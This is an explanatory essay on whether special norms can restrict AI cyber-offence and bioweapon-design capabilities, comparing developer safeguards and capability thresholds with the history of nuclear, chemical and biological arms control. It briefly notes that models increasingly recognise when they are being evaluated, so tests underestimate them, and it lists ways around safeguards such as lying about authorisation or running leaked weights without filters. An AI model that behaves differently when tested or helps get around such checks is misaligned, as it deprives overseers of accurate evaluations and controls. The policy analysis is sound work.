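# Can Special Norms Keep Specific AI Capabilities Restricted? Autonomous Cyber-Offence and Bioweapon Design

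## What does it mean to restrict one AI capability and leave the rest alone?

A special norm is a shared rule that singles out one capability for stricter treatment than the technology around it. Two AI capabilities have attracted many such rules. One is autonomous cyber-offence, in which an AI system finds and exploits weaknesses in computer systems over many steps without a human directing each one. The other is helping to design or produce biological weapons. Companies and governments have tried to restrict both while still allowing the same systems to write software and assist in laboratories.

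A capability restriction is any measure that limits who may build, hold, share or use a given AI capability. A company that keeps a model to itself has restricted a capability, but a norm exists only once other parties expect such restraint and treat a departure from it as a breach.

Both capabilities are dual use, meaning that they serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an early demonstration in which researchers made trivial changes to a tool for making molecules less toxic so that it raised toxicity instead.

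### Why the skill comes with the rest

Most of the systems at issue are general-purpose models. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, attribute the breadth of these models to how developers train them. A language model learns by filling in missing words across very large amounts of text. It builds an internal representation of that text, which it then uses for later tasks, including ones it was not trained to do. This procedure does not separate hacking or virology from the rest of what the model learns.

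To repair a flaw that lets outsiders crash a server, a model has to read the code, notice where the program mishandles its input and work out which input triggers the fault. An attacker has to do the same. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, encountered this overlap in April 2026 with a model named Claude Mythos Preview. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the company had not explicitly trained the model to attack software. They attribute the ability to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at patching flaws. On known flaws in the Firefox browser, the earlier Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits (programs that turn a flaw into an attack) twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. This is a developer's account of its own model,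 and the ordinary training text could still have included plenty of security material.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* reports that Anthropic experimented with reducing cyber ability specifically while training Opus 4.7. Anthropic later withheld cyber training from Opus 5, but the model's cyber ability rose anyway. According to Anthropic's figures, reported by Quartz (2026), Opus 5 found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time in one test, compared with 80% for Mythos 5, but it built working exploits in only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. Withholding the training may therefore have limited exploitation but had very little effect on discovery. The comparison can't confirm this, because the two models presumably differ in more than their cyber training.

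Biology shows a similar overlap. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3, a general model, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* lists a gain of 7.7 percentage points over the previous model in predicting how changes to a protein's sequence affect its function. Drug designers want that skill, and someone working on a toxin might want it too. Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, to predict or propose new sequences. They are narrower than a chatbot but pose the same dual-use problem.

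Restricting one ability therefore also restricts some legitimate work that relies on the same underlying skills. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5, a public model with Mythos-level ability behind safeguards, it conceded that benign requests would sometimes trigger those safeguards.

More broadly, Wang and colleagues would have regulators focus on uses and impacts and mostly leave the model alone. They argue that a rule for a whole general-purpose model can be based on little besides technical properties such as size and computing power, which track harm poorly. This objection applies less to a special norm, since the ability to write exploits is much more closely tied to harm than model size is. But someone has to measure that ability, and Wang and colleagues also argue that scores on capability tests are often only weakly related to performance on real tasks.

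### Norms, laws, policies and standards

A special norm can take several institutional forms, and they differ mainly in who enforces them.

A norm, in the plain sense, is a shared expectation about conduct, and it needs no written text or court. Others enforce it by criticising a party that breaks it, refusing to cooperate with that party, or dropping their own restraint in return. A law comes from a state, which can enforce it by fining, prosecuting or withdrawing a licence. Much of the law that would bear on frontier AI is still only proposed. For example, *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a Californian package of November 2026 that includes emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories.

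A company policy binds the company that wrote it and, through the terms of service, its customers. The company enforces it by refusing requests, closing accounts and holding back releases. It can also rewrite the policy. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began revising its Preparedness Framework, which sets out when its models need stronger safeguards, in August 2026, after an unreleased model named Astra neared the framework's highest cyber level. The new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, so the revised framework seems stricter in at least one respect. OpenAI could loosen the framework by the same procedure. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. They note that most AI risk management remains voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are starting to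 make some practices legally required.

Members of an occupation hold one another to a professional standard. Employers, journals, certifying bodies and colleagues enforce it, and the usual penalty is damage to a person's career. Security researchers, for instance, customarily tell a software maintainer about a flaw and give them time to fix it before publishing the details. Carlini and colleagues followed that custom when they withheld details of more than 99% of the vulnerabilities they had found, because nobody had patched them yet.

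The forms overlap a good deal. A legislature can write a company's policy into law, and an employer can make a professional custom a condition of employment.

### Four points at which to draw a line

A restriction can apply to building a capability, holding it, sharing it or using it.

A restriction at the building stage keeps a model from gaining the ability. Anthropic's decision to leave cyber training out of Opus 5 is an attempt at this. Similarly, developers can leave the genomes of viruses that infect humans out of a biological design tool's training data.

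A line drawn at holding allows the capability to exist but controls who possesses it and how it is protected. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes how the company responded to early evidence about Astra by strengthening its monitoring and the security of its research environments. Months of ordinary product safeguards are no help if a model escapes or leaks before launch. For biology, the obvious case is guarding a model's weights against a state weapons programme. The weights are the model's learned parameters, and they are all a thief needs to run it.

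Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview by limiting who could use it. Under Project Glasswing, it shared the model only with a limited group of industry partners and open-source developers, who were to use it for defence. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, suggests how access might be limited in a similar way for biology. SecureBio sorted 542 test prompts into three tiers: the most dangerous topics, which it thinks developers should restrict; risky research topics, which it would open to verified researchers; and ordinary biology, which it would open to everyone. The tiers are meant for judging models' refusals and aren't an access scheme in force.

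A restriction on use keeps the model generally available but blocks particular requests. Anthropic states in its system card for Opus 5, which reports the model's test results and safeguards, that users may search source code for vulnerabilities but may not search compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which most commercial software ships, because attackers more commonly search binaries. The DeepLearning.AI article *Behold Mythos!* describes how classifiers (smaller programs that screen each prompt) flag biology requests to Fable 5, which then either refuses them or passes them to a weaker model.

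Drawing the line earlier hurts legitimate users more, since defenders and vaccine researchers can't use a skill that nobody builds. Later lines hurt them less but depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Once the weights are public, anyone who runs a private copy can avoid a filter on the developer's servers.

### Thresholds, and how developers test for them

Developers usually impose these restrictions only once a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of measured ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. The usual form is an if-then commitment: if a model can do X, the developer delays release or further development until protections Y are in place.

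Most thresholds of this kind concern uplift, which is how much an AI system improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other available help. For example, a chatbot that repeats a textbook provides little uplift to someone who already owns the textbook.

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2024), Karnofsky proposed six thresholds, or "tripwires". The list is nearly two years old and he offered it as a sketch, but it shows well what the wording of a usable threshold has to contain.

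| Tripwire | Whose ability rises | What counts as crossing it |
|---|---|---|
| Basic chemical and biological weapons | A person with a college education, moderate time and money, and no deep expertise | Advice as effective as a human expert's, giving a substantial chance of producing and releasing a potentially catastrophic weapon |
| Advanced chemical and biological weapons | Several state programmes with moderate resources | Performance at least equal to a well-resourced team of top experts in 2023 |
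| General cyber operations | A state programme with moderate resources | Parity with the top intelligence services in remote technical operations |
| Vulnerability discovery and exploitation | Not specified | A dramatic acceleration in finding novel, high-value vulnerabilities or exploits |
| Persuasion | Professional persuaders | A dramatic rise in effect per dollar spent |
| AI research and development | Developers of AI | All the work of a top company's main research teams at similar cost, or a dramatic acceleration over the pace of 2022–2024 |

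The first three wordings specify an actor, a task and a standard of comparison. The fourth specifies no actor and uses the word "dramatic", which is too vague to apply without a number (Karnofsky gives illustrative figures in footnotes). Company thresholds at the time were even vaguer. OpenAI's, for example, depended partly on whether a model gave "meaningfully improved assistance" to people with basic training.

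Karnofsky included a capability on his list of tripwires only if it connected to a plausible threat, called for safeguards that are hard to put in place, and might arrive fairly soon. It also had to carry a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. He thought the case for damage on this scale was weaker for both cyber tripwires than for some of the others, whereas for biological weapons he cited the trillions lost to COVID-19. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

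The most direct way to test whether a model has crossed the first tripwire would be to give it to determined non-experts, ask them to make a weapon, and compare them with a control group that has only the internet and textbooks. Nobody can run that test, so Karnofsky proposes a "limit eval", the hardest test that evaluators could run in practice, such as having the model walk an amateur through a safe laboratory task of equal difficulty. Evaluators then build tests that are easier to run, each covering skills that the limit eval would require. A model that fails one of these is probably well below the threshold. If it passes, it may still lack some other skill, so evaluators have to move on to a harder test.

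Cyber testing has quickly become more realistic. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) started in 2023 by asking a chatbot questions, moved on to capture-the-flag challenges (exercises in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden token), and now simulates multi-step attacks on whole networks. Biological testing has moved more slowly. Evaluators use harmless substitute tasks, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, partly because a realistic study might break national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention. Early uplift studies, which had few participants and used models that were soon out of date, found small effects or none. According to Bengio and colleagues, a more recent study found that models without safeguards gave substantial help on proxy tasks for acquiring a bioweapon.

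The final step is a judgement, and it often depends on what the tests could not rule out. In 2025 Anthropic had no definitive evidence that Claude Opus 4 had reached the relevant threshold, but released it under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that further testing would show this. OpenAI took the same precautionary approach with ChatGPT Agent. In 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its upper biological and chemical threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Tests can also underestimate a model's abilities. Models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated, and outside teams have sometimes drawn more cyber ability out of a model than its developer measured before release.

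### What would count as success

Whether a special norm can last depends on what it is meant to achieve, and people who argue about these norms often have different outcomes in mind.

The most ambitious aim is permanent absence, where nobody ever has the capability. Every developer able to build it would have to refrain indefinitely, and since hacking skill arrives with coding skill, they might have to hold back coding as well. A weaker aim is limited access, where the capability exists but only vetted people can reach it. Under non-use, many parties may have the capability, and the norm succeeds as long as they refrain from the forbidden act, so only their conduct shows whether it is working. The most modest aim is delay, which a restriction can achieve even if it later expires. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which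 defenders can find and fix weaknesses before offensive capabilities become widely available.

Whether Project Glasswing succeeded depends on which aim we judge it by. It could not achieve permanent absence, because Anthropic had already built the model. It limited access for a few months, until Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and shifted the restriction from sharing to use. The list of approved partners gives us almost no evidence about non-use, by the partners or anyone else. The project's value as a delay depends on how many of those unpatched vulnerabilities maintainers fixed in the meantime. A delay of a few months would probably help less in biology, where the equivalent of a patch may be a new vaccine.

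## Why have some weapons stayed forbidden while others became ordinary?

No country has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. European armies in the Second World War had large stocks of poison gas but used almost none of it on the battlefield. But governments had also agreed that submarines should not sink merchant ships without warning and had condemned the bombing of cities, and by 1942 several of the major belligerents were doing both. Anyone who wants a lasting limit on an AI capability is hoping for something like the nuclear result, so it matters why some of these limits held and others did not.

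### Why "none" is easier to hold than "few"

Thomas Schelling, an economist who applied game theory to nuclear strategy, thought the destructiveness of nuclear weapons only partly explained nuclear restraint. In *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), he pointed out that by about 1960 engineers could make nuclear weapons with a smaller yield than the largest conventional bombs, yet the small ones remained as off-limits as the large ones. He concluded that nuclear weapons are unique largely because people perceive them as unique.

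His explanation of how a shared perception can restrain enemies comes from an earlier book, *Arms and Influence*, which Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) excerpts at length. Suppose two countries at war would both prefer to keep it limited but can't negotiate terms. Each has to show by its actions which limits it is observing and guess which ones the other will accept, and they may get only one chance. They need a focal point, a conspicuous line that both can settle on without negotiating because each expects the other to notice it. "No gas" is such a line. "Some gas" would require the two sides to decide separately how much, where and against whom, and reach the same answers. Nuclear weapons pose the same problem, since a country that allows itself to use one on a bridge will soon find a second target almost as compelling.

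Schelling thought zero had the advantage of being a limit both sides could find, but he didn't claim it was the best or fairest one. He allowed that some partial limits on gas might have made sense, and that many might have favoured neither side. All the European belligerents had signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed chemical weapons in war. Schelling thought the protocol only offered them a rule they could keep if they chose to, and that the threat of retaliation with gas enforced it.

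A norm against any use of a weapon can also grow stronger with time. In 1953 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, wanted to "remove the taboo" on nuclear weapons, and President Eisenhower approved a policy of considering them as available for use as other munitions. By 1964, after 19 years in which no country had used one, President Johnson was calling their use "a political decision of the highest order". Schelling thought those 19 years were part of the reason for the change. Through the 1960s the Soviet government officially denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, but it spent heavily on aircraft that could drop conventional bombs, a capability that would have been useless in any war that was bound to go nuclear. The Soviet Union later lost a war in Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons, and Schelling never came across any public discussion of whether it might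 use them there.

Keeping a clear line against nuclear explosions meant giving up some potentially useful things. Engineers had hoped to dig canals and harbours with "peaceful" nuclear explosions, but opponents argued that these would get the world used to nuclear explosions in general. Schelling saw arms controllers dismiss without argument a 1970s proposal to generate clean electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs underground. Critics of the neutron bomb, a small weapon that kills mainly by radiation, feared that commanders would find it too tempting to use. These sacrifices were fairly small, because hardly anyone needed a nuclear explosion. But a comparable ban on everything that resembles hacking would stop defenders from finding and repairing flaws in their own software.

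Most AI thresholds are also matters of degree. One of Karnofsky's tripwires, a "dramatic acceleration" in finding vulnerabilities, is closer to "some gas" than to "no gas", because two rival developers interpreting it separately could easily stop in different places. A rule of "no help with building a biological weapon" is closer to "no gas". Almost no legitimate user wants that help, though developers still have to decide what counts as help.

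### Conspicuous lines that failed

A clear line is not enough by itself to keep a weapon forbidden. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022) lists what governments prohibited at the Hague in 1899: poison gas, bombs dropped from balloons, and bullets that expand or flatten in the body. Both sides still used gas in the First World War. The wording of the ban helped Germany, because it covered only gas delivered by projectile, and the German army opened its campaign at Ypres in 1915 by releasing chlorine from cylinders. Schelling later gave "gas only when carried by projectile" as an example of a complicated, partial limit. The 1899 rule was also a partial limit, but it banned gas only when carried by projectile, whereas Schelling's example would allow it only then.

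The ban on balloon bombing lasted only five years, and several of the great military powers declined to renew it in 1907. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through". He expected that a country could save itself only by killing the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed its own. When war began in 1939, Britain and Germany both accepted President Roosevelt's appeal not to bomb civilians. But they could still attack military targets in or near a city, and bombers flying at night often missed by miles. People on the ground could not tell whether a raid was a navigational error or a change of policy. In August 1940 German aircraft bombed central London, apparently by mistake, and the British raided Berlin the next night. Within two years British crews were deliberately aiming at whole cities.

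Britain proposed abolishing submarines at the Washington conference of 1921–22, but other powers refused. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 required submarines to get a merchant ship's passengers and crew to safety before sinking it, and Germany accepted the rule in 1936. To follow this rule, a submarine had to surface, which gave up the concealment that made it valuable and exposed it to any guns the merchant ship carried. A German submarine torpedoed the liner *Athenia* without warning on the first day of Britain's war, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

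These failures fit Schelling's argument, since both rules allowed the weapon under conditions. They fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that navies and air forces badly wanted to do what the rules prohibited. Gas was less attractive. Schelling remarks that the military profession traditionally despises poison, and an army that used gas could expect the enemy to use it too. Because the weapons with blurred limits were also the more useful ones, we can't tell from these three cases how much each factor contributed.

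### Is there really a taboo?

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald proposed that there is a nuclear taboo, which is stronger than a convention. She writes that a taboo "connotes such qualities as absoluteness, unthinkingness, and taken-for-grantedness" (quoted in Schwartz 2024, *The Nuclear Taboo Is a Myth*). A leader who merely follows a convention might consider a nuclear strike and reject it because of the consequences, whereas a leader under a taboo would not consider it at all, much as most people never consider cannibalism.

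Richard Price makes a related argument about gas in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). He argues that neither its cruelty nor its limited military value can account for the ban, since armies have accepted many other cruel weapons. Much of his explanation is that diplomats prohibited gas shells in 1899, before any army had used them. Gas therefore needed a special justification from the start, and later governments continued to treat it differently from other weapons. That distinction survived the large-scale use of gas in 1915–18, in violation of the ban, and, more recently, the use of chemical weapons in Syria.

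If using a weapon is taboo in this strong sense, changing what people believe about its costs and benefits should not easily change their view of whether using it is wrong, as Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011) explains. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, tested this in a survey experiment that presented the American public with nuclear and conventional strikes on critical targets. Respondents were much more willing to use nuclear weapons when these had the military advantage. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Where Is the Nuclear Taboo* (2011), which discusses an early version of the paper, reports that the effect grew as the gap in success rates widened. Most of those who still preferred conventional weapons worried about setting a dangerous precedent and did not cite moral aversion.

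Sagan and Valentino followed this with an experiment in 2017. According to Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing*, they gave three nationally representative groups of American adults mock Associated Press articles that described a war with Iran in scenarios roughly parallel to the American bombing of Japan in 1945. The respondents did not treat first use of nuclear weapons as taboo, and they were only weakly committed to sparing civilians.

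Similar surveys in China, Britain, France and Israel have found majorities or near-majorities willing to support nuclear use by their own government if it would save their soldiers' lives or be more effective militarily. Schwartz tested whether people would be less forgiving of foreign countries, using experiments in the United States and India that kept the scenario fixed and randomly varied which country used the weapon. Between 37 and 54 percent of respondents supported nuclear use by a foreign country, and support was no lower for an ally or partner than for their own government. Schwartz (2024), the journal article behind the essay, contrasts this with NSC 68, a US strategy document of 1950, which predicted that nuclear war would raise proportionately more moral doubt abroad than at home.

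Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the 2013 and 2017 studies used fictitious scenarios without real political stakes, and they based their own experiment on statements Donald Trump made about nuclear weapons before the 2016 election. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, published in *International Organization*, calls the survey evidence impressive but contested and argues that the theory behind it is flawed. Results also vary with framing. A study summarised in World BEYOND War's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support* found that vivid information about the effects of a nuclear attack lowered approval. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), which draws on variations of the Iran scenario run since 2019, concludes that people have no general approach to nuclear weapons in war because so much depends on context and on the individual. Schwartz himself points out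 that none of the targets in his scenarios had nuclear weapons, and that many respondents opposed a strike even though he had spelled out its benefits.

The most serious reply is probably that the public does not decide. Lawyers, Guns & Money observed in 2011 that virtually nobody in either American party had talked seriously about using nuclear weapons in a preventive war against Iran. That is some evidence of a taboo among officials, but the historical record supports the idea less. Dulles certainly thought about using nuclear weapons, and Schwartz notes that policymakers have seriously considered it many times.

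Schelling's weaker version holds up rather well against this evidence. It requires people to expect bad consequences from crossing the line, even if they are wrong, and Press and colleagues found this fear among the Americans who opposed nuclear use. President Nixon said that using nuclear weapons in Vietnam would have caused a "domestic and international uproar". If Schwartz is right, leaders like Nixon may have overestimated the reaction abroad, but the belief could still restrain them as long as nobody tested it. A norm about AI lacks the decades of history behind the nuclear norm, so for now it would have to rest on expected consequences, with very little help from habit or revulsion.

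### A treaty that one party broke in secret

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but allows work on the same organisms for peaceful purposes. It gave inspectors no right to check whether members complied. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially served civilian medicine. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

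Trager argues that the treaty still mattered because it changed what states and scientists could do openly. When he wrote in 2022, Syria was the only state that had recently claimed to possess biological weapons, and scientists could not admit to working on them. He thinks the treaty has probably greatly reduced the weapons' influence on world affairs. This seems plausible, because a government that denies having a weapon can't easily threaten anyone with it, parade it or sell it, and has to recruit its scientists under a cover story.

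But a state's silence is weak evidence that it has no such weapons, since the Soviet Union was silent about its own. Trager concedes that nobody can be sure what states would have built and used without the convention. He expects they would have used the weapons more, because some leaders have been willing to shock and intimidate their rivals and their own populations. The convention clearly did not eliminate the weapons. It more plausibly discouraged their use and open spread, although fear of retaliation and doubts about the weapons' usefulness would also have discouraged both.

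### What inspectors need to see, and what else they would learn

In 2023, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe offered a general theory of why states can verify some agreements and not others. Each party needs enough information to catch the other cheating, but the inspections that provide it may also expose secrets that an enemy could exploit. Two properties of a technology determine how severe this dilemma is.

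Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the forbidden use of a technology from the permitted one. Vaynman and Volpe mostly use it to mean telling military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether both versions come from the same production process, how their owners deploy them, and how fast someone could convert one into the other. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship has, so intelligence services can monitor a limit on battleships from a distance. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so someone has to go inside to check. Agreements therefore need more monitoring when distinguishability is low.

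Integration is how deeply a technology is embedded in the civilian economy and in military organisations. It rises as the technology becomes cheaper and takes on more tasks. When integration is high, each inspection can do more damage. Inspectors at a drone factory might learn about the weak points of other military drones, the country's capacity to build more in wartime, and its manufacturers' trade secrets, whereas inspectors at a nuclear plant learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

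Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 weapons technologies on both properties. Some of these changed over time, which produced 29 cases.

| Distinguishability | Integration | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 2: early space technology; long-range rockets from 1970 | Agreements on both, with few obstacles to monitoring |
| Low | Low | 6, including nuclear and chemical technology, and biotechnology before 1953 | Agreements on these three, through narrow rules or intrusive inspections; none on early firearms, early rockets or hypersonic vehicles |
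| High | High | 16, including warships, aircraft and armoured vehicles | Many agreements, with intelligence services or restricted inspections as the check |
| Low | High | 5: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology from 1953, space technology from 1970 | Almost none; the Biological Weapons Convention is the exception, and it lacks verification |

Their most convincing evidence comes from technologies that moved between categories while the rivals stayed the same. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. At the time, Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch facilities, so the Americans demanded inspections and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos, while larger space rockets flew from well-known launch sites. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two governments agreed to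 limits in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks.

By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both armed forces and commercial firms had come to depend on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Soviets wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon, and the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could disclose too much. The same governments signed other arms treaties during those years, including one in 1987 with highly intrusive inspections, so general hostility does not fully explain the failure.

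Nuclear technology shows why low integration helps. During negotiations over the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, West German officials worried that inspectors would steal secrets from their nuclear industry, but they raised no concern about the rest of the economy or the army. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

Vaynman and Volpe's theory has limits. They did the coding themselves, several of the categories are small, and half the cases with low distinguishability and low integration produced no agreement. They count the Biological Weapons Convention as support for their theory because the treaty can't verify compliance. That is fair for a theory of verification, but we learn little from it about whether an unverified norm can influence behaviour. The norm against nuclear use, for instance, needs no inspectors, because everybody would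 notice a nuclear attack. For technologies with low distinguishability and high integration, which they call a "dead zone" for arms control, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting behaviour rather than the capability. But states can then respond only after the damage is done.

Biology and cyber-offence both fall into the dead zone, for somewhat different reasons. Biological weapons belong to small specialised units, but related civilian technology is widespread. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives the example of a fermenter, which may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Daley adds that political disputes, including those over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls, also helped to defeat the attempt to give the biological convention inspectors. Inspecting a cyber weapon can destroy its value. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu,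 Jordan and Trager, 2024) observes that a cyber weapon gets almost all its value from secrecy, whereas explosives are just as explosive after they have been counted.

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone too, but they are extrapolating, since their dataset excluded technologies that mainly enhance other weapons. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, agrees that general-purpose models combine high integration with low distinguishability, but thinks that distinguishability varies over a model's development. A finished language model for customer support can easily be switched to intelligence analysis. Among the inputs to training, computing power is the most promising for telling civilian from military activity. Daley places large computing clusters between missile silos and biotechnology. Thousands of advanced chips need a building, power and cooling, which outsiders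 can observe, but the same cluster may serve both commercial products and intelligence agencies. Monitors checking what a cluster was training might also learn how quickly the state could mobilise its computing power.

Special norms are hard to monitor because the activity monitors are most likely to detect, a large training run, contributes to all of a model's capabilities, while the norm restricts only one, such as the ability to break into networks. A data centre's power consumption doesn't reveal whether the model has that ability. Daley warns that even evidence of general capability will become harder to detect, because developers can now add capabilities by letting a model reason for longer, without a new training run.

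### Have great powers ever given up something they needed?

A more sceptical explanation for the successes is that states renounced only weapons they could do without. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that there is no clear historical case of major powers agreeing not to develop a powerful military technology unless they had a ready substitute. They test the claim on three treaties that look like counterexamples.

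The Biological Weapons Convention best supports the view that states accept bans on weapons they have little use for. Biological weapons could harm the side that used them, and the nuclear powers already had something better. British analysts at the time judged that biological warfare had a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb". The ban also denied a cheap weapon to weaker states. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibited placing nuclear weapons in orbit but not developing them, and the superpowers had largely given up on weaponising space by then. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences that did not yet work well, and the United States withdrew once the technology began to look viable.

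Other treaties fit the claim less easily. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans weapons that armies had stockpiled for battle, and it includes inspections, but the major powers had alternatives. Schelling was confident that if Iraq had used chemical weapons to devastating effect in 1991, and the American president had felt compelled to escalate, the military would have chosen battlefield nuclear weapons over gas. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, then the most prestigious weapons in the world, but it only capped their tonnage, and navies could spend the money on cruisers and submarines instead. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is harder to dismiss, because the superpowers destroyed an entire class of working weapons under close inspection. Both still kept long-range missiles, as well as missiles on aircraft and ships.

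The claim holds up, though partly because "substitute" is such a flexible word. If a state gives up a weapon, a sceptic can nearly always find another that served some of the same purposes. A fair test would require someone to say beforehand which technologies have substitutes, and as far as these cases show, nobody has done that. The claim is also about developing weapons, and restraint in using them has sometimes gone further. The Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using its nuclear weapons, even though its conventional forces were evidently not an adequate substitute.

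If the substitute argument is roughly right, it applies very differently to the two AI capabilities. A nuclear-armed state would lose little from a ban on using AI to design biological weapons, because it has had better weapons for decades. A weak state or a terrorist group would lose more, and the argument gives no reason to expect restraint from them. Autonomous cyber-offence gives major powers a way to spy on and sabotage one another without starting a war, which they can't do with nuclear weapons.

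## Can offensive cyber capability be separated from ordinary security work?

Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone concerns an inspector who has to judge another state's technology from outside. An AI developer has a much closer view, because it can read the requests customers send to its model and, when the model works as an agent, the commands the model runs. The developer can restrict attacks while permitting security work only if the two look different in those records.

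### The stages of an attack

A typical attack starts with someone finding a flaw by reading a program's code or feeding it strange inputs until it misbehaves. Software maintainers and paid auditors do the same thing with the same tools. Ownership of the code doesn't separate the two groups well, because much important software is open source and anybody can search it. Anthropic's rule for Opus 5, which permits searching source code but not compiled binaries, sorts people by the material they work on. This may permit quite a lot. *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, published by The Decoder, reports that when the security firm XBOW tested Mythos Preview with ten experts, the model missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it also had the source code.

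Many suspected flaws turn out to be harmless, so the next step is to confirm the flaw, usually by writing a small input that makes the program crash or leak data. A maintainer with hundreds of bug reports wants to see such an input before working on a fix, and an attacker wants one to know that the flaw is worth pursuing. The two inputs could be identical. Defenders run theirs on a private copy or on a system they are responsible for. Attackers eventually run theirs on someone else's system, though careful ones test it on a private copy first.

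Building an exploit means turning a flaw into control over the machine. Modern software has several layers of protection, so this can take several flaws used in sequence. Fewer defenders do this work, but some have to, because a flaw that looks minor alone may be critical when combined with others. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an example in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for security work, to find a place where V8 skipped a safety check, which could let an attacker read and overwrite memory. They also found a second flaw that offered a way out of V8's protective sandbox. An attacker would have done the same work to find and check this chain of flaws, but the researchers then reported it privately to Google, which issued a fix.

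Once inside a network, an intruder maps it, steals credentials, and moves from machine to machine until they reach their target. Companies hire penetration testers and red teams to do the same, so that they learn about the route before a criminal finds it. The owner's permission makes the test legitimate, but a model carrying out the commands has only the user's claim that permission was given.

A request reveals more about its purpose when it concerns the last stage of an intrusion, when the intruder uses the access. A red team may copy a sample file to prove it got in, but it has no reason to encrypt a hospital's records and demand payment. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which lets security professionals apply for fewer restrictions, prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data or devices at every level of access. Cycode, a security vendor that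 joined the programme, describes a second category of "high-risk dual-use" work that has clear defensive applications, such as exploiting vulnerabilities.

The target is therefore a loose guide to whether someone finding, confirming and exploiting a flaw is attacking or defending. Authorisation separates the two inside a network, and content helps mainly at the end, when the intruder is already inside. Autonomy doesn't separate them at any stage. An agent that works unsupervised through the night is as useful to a hospital's security team as to the gang attacking the hospital, and it lets one person attack or protect more systems.

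### Five places to draw the line

A developer could base its rule on the topic of a request, the stage of the work, the user, the target or the degree of autonomy. Any of these rules would block some legitimate security work and allow some offensive work.

| Basis of the rule | What it would wrongly block | What it would wrongly allow |
|---|---|---|
| Topic: refuse requests about hacking | Teaching, code review, malware analysis, incident response | Attack steps that look like ordinary programming or system administration |
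| Stage: allow finding flaws, refuse exploits | Testers who must prove that a flaw is serious | Attackers who need help only with finding the flaw |
| User: serve only verified people | Hobbyists, new firms and others who can't document their work | A dishonest employee of an approved firm, or a thief using its account |
| Target: allow work only on systems the user may test | Honest research on other people's products | A user who lies about permission, or who builds an exploit on a private copy and uses it elsewhere |
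| Autonomy: require a person to approve each important step | Defenders with thousands of machines to check | A patient attacker who approves every step |

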